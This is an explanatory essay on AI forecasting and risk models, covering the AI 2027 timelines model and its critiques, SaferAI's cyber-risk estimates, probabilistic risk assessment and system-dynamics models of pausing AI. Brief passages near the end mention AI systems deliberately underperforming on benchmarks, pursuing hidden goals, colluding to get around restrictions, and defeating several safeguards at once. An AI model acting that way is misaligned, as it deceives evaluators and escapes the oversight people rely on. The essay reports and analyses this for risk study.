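| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | about 137 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

Neither the starting horizon nor the target affects the 45-month limit. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, while the other chose a month and a half. That disagreement shifts the forecast arrival date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months on the faster curve.

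The model then moved the dates earlier to allow for AI systems helping with AI research. It set the speed of research at about 1.1 times what it would be without AI. In Lifland's settings, this rises to 8.5 times when a superhuman coder arrives.

### What a critic found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked through the model's code and published a long critique. One objection was that the forecasters had barely explained the 10% figure and had used it in every run with the faster curve, even though their Monte Carlo simulation drew many other inputs at random. The limit would be 90 months if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, and 30 months if it took 15% less, but the spread of the model's output didn't reflect this uncertainty.

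A more basic fault appeared when titotal ran the model over past years to see whether it reproduced what had happened, a test called a backcast. The forecasters had not tried this before publishing. The model put the speed of research in 2022 at about 0.6 times the speed without AI, which implied that AI tools had been slowing researchers down. But one of the forecasters had estimated in the same write-up that the tools made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

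The problem was the model's rule for filling in speeds between the start and the superhuman coder. The rule raised the speed by a fixed percentage for each unit of progress, so speeds far enough in the past fell below 1. It also gave a speed of about 3 halfway to the superhuman coder. If the model had applied the fixed percentage only to the amount above 1, the halfway speed would have been about 1.9, and past speeds would have levelled off at 1.

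The forecasters preferred their second, more complex method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They put that score at 1.5. To predict when AI would reach it, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which required them to assume a ceiling. They chose 2.0 and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. But all of these ceilings are above 1.5, so AI was bound to pass the best human score eventually, whereas a ceiling of 1.4 would have kept it from ever doing so. titotal also found that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve. It used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in, which Lifland described as "informed" by the curve.

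titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 time-horizon measurements. Both curves rose faster than an exponential and fitted the data almost equally well. By 2030, the curve with steadily shrinking doubling times reached an infinite horizon, while the other reached a horizon of a few months.

The *AI 2027* model's code did not produce the graphed curve that many readers took for the model's prediction. Lifland checked the curve against real simulation runs and agreed that it did not represent the model. Members of the *AI 2027* team had plotted a new AI system on the graph and described the result as weak evidence for their forecast, but a measurement that falls on this curve is not evidence for the model.

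### What the forecasters conceded

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project rejected most of the criticisms but accepted that the research-speed rule was a bug. Fixing it delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, all the corrections and a few small improvements by the project moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

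The forecasters call changes of this size normal for a young field, and they may be right. But the 27-month shift came mainly from people examining the model, and hardly at all from new information about AI. People who used the original output in April 2025 could not tell from its uncertainty range that examining the model might change the forecast this much.

With the bug fixed, the backcast of research speed and the faster-than-exponential backcast of time horizons both look much better. The forecasters attribute the second result to luck because they had not tested it beforehand. They argue that backcasts deserve only limited weight because the past data are few and noisy. That is a good reason not to trust a model just because it passes, but a failed backcast can still reveal a real error, as it did here.

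A reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because on this curve the horizon doubles more slowly for less capable systems. A system three doublings behind, with a horizon of just under two minutes, would need 6.2 months for its next doubling, and the limit would move from 45 months to 62. This adjustment makes the curve consistent, but the limit still depends entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each subsequent one.

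### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The forecasters now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45% of the weight.

Their main argument is based on the possibility of an infinite time horizon. A time horizon measures tasks by how long people need for them. If an AI system is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate may not drop below 80% at any length, and its horizon is then infinite. METR has made a similar argument. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if a system with an infinite horizon is ever built, growth must at some point have been faster than steady doubling.

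titotal finds an infinite horizon unreasonable, because even a thousand-year task would be an extraordinary achievement. Lifland replies with a thought experiment about human coders sped up a hundredfold. If a coder has a 2% chance of completing a task in one attempt, and can make 100 independent attempts and recognise success, the chance of completing it is 87%. On this view a very capable system does not need to find long tasks easy, only to be much faster than the people who set the standard.

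The argument is persuasive about where horizons end up, but it doesn't show when their growth will speed up. Horizons could double steadily for years and shoot up only near the end. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable but expect the speed-up to come earlier, because long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. They argue that once an AI system has those skills, moving from one-year projects to two-year projects should be easier than moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

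Lifland tried to estimate how the effort per doubling changes by judging how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling should take about 93% of the effort of the one before, and comparing weeks with years implied about 70%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the original formula gives a limit of 64 months for 93% and 15 months for 70%. He chose a median of 92% for the next model, partly because 70% fits the past badly. As he says, this isn't very strong evidence, but there is little else available.

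METR's time-horizon measurements are consistent with either growth that keeps accelerating or a single change to a faster steady pace. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The measurements also became less precise as AI systems outgrew the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three and a half doublings.

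The choice of tasks makes an even larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on easy-to-check software tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. A forecaster who says that a superhuman coder needs a one-year horizon therefore has to specify which tasks the horizon is measured on.

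### A new model and moving dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a larger one, the AI Futures Model. Each doubling of the time horizon now requires a certain increase in effective compute instead of a certain number of months, so a slowdown in chip production makes the predicted dates later. The first milestone is an Automated Coder, a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

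The model then tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It classifies an AI system as a Superhuman AI Researcher once the system matches the best human researcher in both taste and coding. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so progress after that depends on whether taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last; otherwise, progress slows until more compute arrives.

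The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes the shift mainly to changes in how it modelled AI's help with research, and says that these changed its views more than new evidence did. Since the same people used different equations with much the same evidence, the shift is a rough minimum for the structural uncertainty, and it is larger than the effect of the bug.

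The project acknowledges that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland also adjusts the output by hand. He moved the new model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar correction to the old model and was glad he did. However, nobody can check whether an allowance for unknown mistakes is the right size.

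The dates soon moved back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Lifland both shortened their doubling times, citing newer METR data. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling time of four months. These are their median dates for an Automated Coder, including personal adjustments:

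| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### Three methods, one set of forecasters

By August 2026 the forecasters had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons, because no one knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that might coincide with full coding automation. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

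A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on how much AI helps programmers today. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

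All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods had produced the same answer "independently", since he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results. If three separate lines of evidence really agreed, that would be a good reason for more confidence, particularly where nobody can observe the outcome.

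The three methods are only partly independent. Each estimates only the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the AI Futures Model then converts each estimate into a date using the same projections of computing power and research progress. If those projections are a year ahead of actual progress, all three dates will be too early.

The same people also chose the parameters for every method, and someone who already expects coding automation in about two years may find values that give that result the most natural. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this possibility and says the forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their values, though Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's output before setting his. Kokotajlo counted a fourth agreement, based on real progress running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* (update to Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading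 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), but he and his colleagues had written that scenario too.

The forecasters all had the same three methods available, but their final medians ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Brendan Halstead's in between. The medians apparently depended more on who chose the parameters and adjustments than on which method they used. A fairer test would give each method to a different forecaster, who would set its parameters without seeing the other results.

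### The surprise of November 2026

Less than three months later, an outside estimate became available for something the model predicts. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast.

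Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. The forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected one soonest, previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

Lifland and colleagues updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. This is reasonable if only the parameters were wrong, but every remaining future still uses the equations that made the new figure look improbable. The researchers recognise this problem and list possible reasons why the model was wrong, but reach no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

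The forecast has returned to 2027, the year in the original story. The 2025 model's date of August 2027 depended partly on a bug and an untested growth factor, whereas the new dates rest mainly on METR's estimate. If a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive in 2027, the forecasters will deserve credit for taking the possibility seriously, but its arrival will not show that the equations they used in 2025 were correct.

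Other commentators agree that progress has sped up but doubt that the evidence supports such a large revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests another possible cause of the speedup, the computing power Anthropic devotes to experiments. He calculates that if this computing power were at twice its trend, it could make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

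Tadepalli also tests the staff's reports of uplift by working out what they imply. In his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. He doubts its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using current AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3.

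His comparison has two weaknesses. The answers come from a different company, and they measure the gain over an older AI model rather than over having no AI. Outsiders have little else to check METR's estimate against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

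## Probabilistic risk models: from attack steps to expected damage

Probabilistic risk models, unlike timeline models, estimate how much harm AI will cause. They multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a particular harm to estimate how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. Engineers developed this approach for nuclear power and spaceflight, and first used it on a large scale in a 1975 study of American reactors.

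### Trees and networks

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Suppose a hospital loses mains power. The backup generator either starts or fails, and if it fails, the batteries either last until the repair or run out. If the generator fails in 5% of power cuts and the batteries run out in 20% of those failures, the operating theatre goes dark in 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, of power cuts.

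A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. During a power cut, a theatre goes dark only if its generator fails and its batteries run out, so the analyst joins these causes with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. The generator fails if it has no fuel or its motor won't start, so the analyst uses an OR gate. If these faults occur independently in 2% and 3% of power cuts, the generator fails with probability 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 5%.

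A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which ones influence which. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its causes' states. This structure makes it easy to include a shared cause. Suppose floods cause one power cut in ten, and the generator fails in 40% of those but in only 1% of the others. When an analyst learns that the generator has failed during a power cut, the probability that a flood caused the cut rises from 10% to 82%. If the batteries are in the same basement as the generator, the analyst should trust them less too.

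Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend these networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* because they can combine expert opinion with test results and update every probability when new evidence arrives. They also think the networks can give meaningful results from scarce data, though they accept that there may be too little data even for that. If a network's probabilities are guesses, analysts can use it to find which guesses most affect the result, but it contains no information beyond those guesses.

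The tables also grow quickly. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, and one with ten needs them for 1,024. Jackson and colleagues point out in their workshop report that a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other, because its arrows cannot form a loop.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published one of the first attempts to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks in this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

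The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities. SaferAI cut these to nine, favouring attacks that had been common and that AI seemed likely to help with. The nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states.

The second step is to break each scenario into quantifiable factors, and the third is to estimate them, mostly from historical data, for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The fourth is to choose measures of AI capability. SaferAI looked at more than 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

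In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor again, assuming that attackers have an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, using this formula:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × damage per success

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of completing each step of the attack, which succeeds only if every step in the model does. SaferAI takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types.

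Suppose 100 actors each make 10 attempts a year at an attack that does $1 million of damage if it succeeds. The attack has five steps, each with a 0.6 chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 0.078, so about 78 of the 1,000 attempts succeed and the expected damage is $78 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success at each step to 0.7, the chance of completing all five rises to 0.168 and the expected damage rises to $168 million a year.

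Each step became a sixth more likely to succeed, but the expected damage more than doubled. With ten steps, the same improvement would multiply the damage by 4.7. Errors compound in the same way, so an expert who overestimates each of five probabilities by 10% overestimates the damage by 61%.

The number of steps therefore matters. *A Methodology* argues that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where defenders could intervene. But splitting a step forces the modeller to list particular ways of completing it, and the list will leave some out. Experts may also picture different methods for different steps, so their combined answers describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

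### When steps are not independent

Multiplying 0.6 by itself five times is correct only if success at each step is independent of success at the others. Attackers differ in skill and targets differ in how well they defend themselves, so the steps are probably not independent.

Suppose half the attackers succeed at each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The average for each step is still 0.6, but the skilled half complete all five steps with probability 0.590 and the unskilled half with probability 0.002, so the overall chance of success is 0.296. The expected damage is therefore $296 million instead of $78 million.

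The simple calculation is wrong because the unskilled attackers soon drop out. Three quarters of those who complete the first step are skilled, which raises the chance of success at the second step, among attackers who reach it, from 0.6 to 0.75. For the remaining steps it is 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89. Multiplying all five probabilities, including the 0.6 for the first step, gives the correct 0.296.

SaferAI tries to get figures like these by asking experts how likely each step is given success at the previous one. Murray and colleagues argue that experts need to consider only the previous step. This is right if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. However, an expert who pictures someone known only to have completed the previous step would answer 0.75 every time after the first, and the product would be 0.190. An expert who pictures an average attacker each time would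 give 0.6 throughout, for a product of 0.078. The highest and lowest products from the three readings of the question differ by nearly a factor of four.

The scenarios reduce this problem somewhat because each one specifies a broad level of attacker skill. SaferAI also ties the estimates to benchmark scores, which accounts for one shared cause, the ability of the AI system. Attackers who use the same system can still differ in other ways.

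The four main factors in the formula may also depend on each other. *A Methodology* acknowledges that more people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to work, but the models don't measure this. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 attackers and a 5% chance of success, the other with 300 attackers and a 15% chance. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives only 20. SaferAI's simulation may capture some of this effect because each run takes all its values from a single expert, and an expert who expects AI to help a lot may give high values throughout.

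Positive dependence can lower the total when an attacker has alternative routes. If two independent routes each have a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.75. If both routes work against exactly the same targets, that chance falls to 0.5.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and the assumption is rarely justified. Estimating every correlation is hardly practical, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Without data, each correlation would be another guess. Adding the shared cause to the model is often better. In the example above, adding one variable for skill removes the whole error.

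### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues compared three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best systems of autumn 2025, and a hypothetical system that can reliably solve every task in the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. For the autumn 2025 systems, they used top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with 2025 AI than without AI. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. The hypothetical system raised the estimates further.

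The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the expected damage fell. The stated reason was that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also identify a second cause, in how the estimates were made. In eight of the nine scenarios, AI models playing the part of experts estimated the uplift, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline.

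This matters because the simulation uses averages, which depend on the whole range. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI calculates the average as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15, which gives an average of 4. If the estimate with AI has a most likely value of 2.5 but ranges only from 1 to 5, its average is 2.7. The average falls by a third even though the most likely value rises by a quarter. The two apparent decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone.

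The seven increases also depend mainly on simulated experts. Human experts estimated uplift only for ransomware attacks on small companies. In that scenario they expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, with differences that could exceed a factor of ten.

Uncertainty almost always grew with AI capability. This makes the model easier to believe, because experts had seen what the AI systems of 2025 could do but had to imagine a system that solves everything.

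The human experts' estimates also rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. This may be because finding flaws in real software is more informative about real attacks than solving puzzles is, in which case evaluators should build more tests like BountyBench. Or it may be because the five BountyBench tasks shown to the experts covered a wider range of difficulty. Murray and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

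They also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in damage. Because the factors multiply, they used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If AI increases the number of attackers by half and doubles their chance of success, the damage triples. The number of attackers accounts for log 1.5 / log 3, or 37%, of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for the other 63%. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

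Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but think comparisons could help defenders set priorities. The ratios are easier to trust than the dollar amounts because an error cancels out if it changes the damage estimates with and without AI by the same factor. If the true number of attackers in the worked example is 200 instead of 100, both estimates double, but AI still multiplies the damage by 2.2. An error that affects only the estimate with AI, such as a range that is too narrow, doesn't cancel.

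### What the models leave out

The nine models hold defences constant while attackers improve. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a year or two, but even a limited response by defenders can greatly reduce the formula's result, because an attack fails if any step fails. In the worked example, reducing one step's probability of success from 0.7 to 0.32 cancels the increase from $78 million to $168 million.

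In the risk models, every attacker also has unrestricted access to the AI system. If safeguards kept half the attackers from using it, expected damage would be $123 million. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because people could still get around them on leading AI models, but they say safeguards will matter more as they improve.

The treatment of extreme losses probably makes the estimates too low. Experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, not for the damage from individual attacks. Suppose 999 in 1,000 successful attacks cost $0.5 million each and one costs $500 million. The average is then about $1 million. With 78 successes a year, about 12 years in 13 have no $500 million attack, and total damage in each is around $39 million. In the remaining year, damage exceeds $500 million. An expert who judges by ordinary years will put the average at half its true value.

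*Dark Speculation* considers the compound Poisson process, a simple insurance model that treats the frequency and size of losses separately. Events occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from a distribution. Simulating many years gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed a given amount. Murray and colleagues think some decision-makers would find this more useful than an average. In their example, the chance of losing more than $500 million in a year is about 7.5%. An insurer can fit the distribution of losses to past claims, but someone modelling AI catastrophes has to choose its tail largely by judgement.

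Some routes to harm are missing from the model. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for the chance that an outcome occurs in a way the diagram doesn't show. *A Methodology* sets this term to zero for simplicity. If an unlisted route independently worked in 5% of attempts, the chance of success in the worked example would rise from 7.8% to 12.4%, and the expected damage would rise to $124 million.

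Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to estimate, because uplift is a multiple of the baseline. If nobody carries out an attack today, its baseline is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The modeller has to estimate the number of future attackers directly, without historical data. SaferAI's preference for common attacks makes its scenarios easier to estimate, but it tends to leave new kinds of attack out of the models.

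Finally, benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of what attackers can do with AI. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several attacks require, so experts had to infer it from technical tasks. AI systems also don't always solve tasks in the order of difficulty the risk models use. Once two systems can solve every task, the risk models give the same estimate for both, even if one is more capable.

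A benchmark can also understate an AI system's ability, either because the testers fail to bring out its full performance or because the system deliberately underperforms. *A Methodology* points out that this would lower the estimates in every risk model. Averaging nine scenarios would not help, because they would all be wrong in the same direction.

### Wide bands and borrowed distributions

When data are this weak, assessors can give less precise estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has them place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide. For example, an assessor might estimate a probability as between 1% and 10% rather than 4%.

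The method is meant to cover many risks roughly rather than a few in detail, giving what its developers call "a mediocre answer to the right question". Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and settings it can use, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same. They then record the steps to harm, the evidence and their assumptions. This searches for overlooked routes to harm more systematically than starting from common attacks, but *A Methodology* objects that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

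Bands have a cost when the assessor multiplies them. *A Methodology* reports that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula for likelihood:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the capability certainly exists and each of the other two probabilities lies between 1% and 10%, the result lies between 0.01% and 1%. Each probability is uncertain by a factor of ten, so their product is uncertain by a factor of 100. With five such steps, the factor would be 100,000. The assessor could narrow the range by assuming that the errors are independent and partly cancel, but this reintroduces the independence assumption that caused problems earlier.

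Bands are also poor for measuring uplift. If one band runs from $100 million to $1 billion, a rise in damage from $110 million to $900 million stays within that band, while a smaller rise from $78 million to $168 million moves the risk up a band. Bands are more useful for sorting a long list of risks than for deciding whether a safeguard has halved one of them.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) takes almost the opposite approach and borrows complete distributions from similar processes that have data. For example, a modeller with no records of AI-controlled warehouse robots could start with timing data for ordinary automated machines. The modeller then adds a small chance of an extreme failure and refits the distribution as real data arrive.

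Perrier demonstrates the idea with a made-up delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. He models the links between these stages in two ways. One uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions while controlling how strongly their values move together. The other uses a Markov chain, in which the business moves between states such as normal operation, minor failure and major failure. The results are in arbitrary units of cost or time:

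| Model | Average | Chance of exceeding a set limit | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 17% | 50 |
| Copula, AI at every stage | 11.8 | 5% | 63 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 4% | 130 |
| Markov chain, AI at every stage | 43.9 | 11% | 211 |

The limit is 30 in the copula model and 100 in the Markov chain, so only comparisons within each model are meaningful. In both models, AI makes the worst outcomes worse, but this result reflects an assumption, because Perrier built extra extreme failures into the AI versions. Perrier also concludes that AI typically improves the average outcome, but this happens only in the copula model. In the Markov chain, AI worsens the average.

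The example also contains a mistake that a simple verification check would catch. Perrier adds a 2% chance of unusually large forecasting errors, but the distribution he borrows for them has an average of only 3.7. The model's ordinary errors average about 8 in size, so the supposedly extreme errors are usually smaller.

The approach makes most sense for frequent, modest failures. A warehouse can collect enough picking times in a few weeks to show whether the borrowed distribution fits. For a catastrophe, the estimate depends on the distribution's tail, and there may be no new data to check the tail against until a catastrophe happens.

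### Biological attacks and loss of control

Researchers have started to apply similar methods to biological weapons. *A Methodology* reports that Righetti estimated in 2025 how much the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled more science students to complete difficult laboratory work. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) automates more of the process. It treats each answer from an AI model as a step that could succeed or fail, and a second program estimates the chance of success by comparing the answer with similar texts. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the steps and weights each success by the expected number of casualties, based on historical data.

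The result is an expected number of casualties per incident, which corresponds to the last two parts of SaferAI's formula. To get a yearly figure, someone would still have to estimate how many people would try and how often. The score also depends on written answers, and a good answer doesn't show that the person reading it could do the practical work.

Loss of control fits the formula less well because it has no historical baseline and the AI system itself may be the attacker. Recent work therefore uses other methods. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explores systems thinking, while *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gives AI models a risk score and tests whether it predicts their behaviour in contained simulations. In some of these simulations, AI systems pursue hidden goals, undermine other systems, or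 cooperate to get around restrictions. A score that predicts these failures would help developers compare AI models, but to convert it into a probability of real harm, they would need to know how often such situations arise outside the laboratory and what would stop them.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently is most misleading when an AI system is trying to evade them. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But an AI system trying to evade them may use the same ability against each one. If any system that defeats one safeguard can defeat them all, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

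## System-dynamics models: stocks, flows and feedback

A system-dynamics model can show how governments and defenders react to damage and how their reactions change what attackers do next, which a chain of attack steps cannot. The engineer Jay Forrester developed the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s.

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of AI chips in use. A flow is a rate of increase or decrease in a stock. If 100,000 chips are in use, and each year companies install 30,000 more and 10,000 wear out, the stock after one year is 120,000. A system-dynamics program repeats this calculation for every stock in small time steps.

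Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* gives the example of filling a glass at a tap, where the rising water leads you to turn the tap off. This is a balancing loop, because it counteracts the change that started it. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change, as when better AI helps researchers build still better AI. Delays can make a balancing loop overshoot. If you watched the glass over a video link with a five-second lag, you would turn the tap off too late and spill water.

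### One ratio

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers do research on AI risk, used system dynamics to study how governments might pause AI development. Besides a large model, the team built a very small one with two main quantities. Capacity is the strength of a self-reinforcing process, such as AI development, and the limiter is the restraint on it. The simplest equations that behave as the team describes are:

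yearly growth of capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

yearly growth of limiter = b × (capacity − limiter)

Here a is the rate at which unrestrained capacity produces more capacity, and b is the rate at which it produces more restraint. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between capacity and limiter grows by (a − b) times its size each year. If b is smaller than a, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and capacity grows linearly. If b is larger, the gap closes and capacity levels off.

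This table shows capacity when it starts at 1, the limiter starts at 0, a is 0.5 and the program takes yearly steps:

| Ratio of b to a | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.13 | 5.10 | 17.63 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 |

Doubling the starting capacity doubles every number in the table, and doubling both rates makes events unfold about twice as fast. Neither changes the kind of curve. The team concludes that only the ratio determines the shape, while everything else affects the timing and the level at which growth stops.

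That level may matter more to a government than the curve's shape. Capacity stops at twice its starting value with a ratio of 2, but at eleven times with a ratio of 1.1. If AI became impossible to control at five times today's capacity, any ratio between 1 and 1.25 would let capacity pass that point before it levels off.

The equations also contain no delay, and adding one can change the shape of the growth curve. If the ratio is still 2 but the limiter responds to the gap as it was two years earlier, capacity stops growing at about 6 instead of 2. With a seven-year delay, it never stops growing and settles at a rate of about 41% a year. The ratio alone decides the outcome only if restraint is immediate, and legislation rarely takes effect that quickly.

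### The full model of a pause

The team's full model has three layers. Technical and market forces drive AI development, which causes present harms and raises the risk of future ones. These harms and risks lead to a political response that can slow development. Safety research benefits from more capable AI but has to keep up with it. Activists speed up the regulatory response to harm, and industry lobbying obstructs it.

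Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the model's assumptions stop holding. The scale keeps the arithmetic simple, but it turns separate events into smooth averages. In the model, a rate of one major scandal every five years produces a small, steady flow of public anger. In reality, a single scandal might lead to a law next month, or come too late to matter.

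The team argues that the model's value lies in making causes explicit, because unnoticed assumptions became "visible and uncomfortable" once someone had to calculate with them. It treats the simulated curves mainly as a consistency check, not as its main result, and reconsiders the logic whenever an outcome looks implausible. This is a sensible way to learn about a subject, but it prevents the output from serving as independent evidence, because the team may revise away an outcome that looks implausible but would have proved correct.

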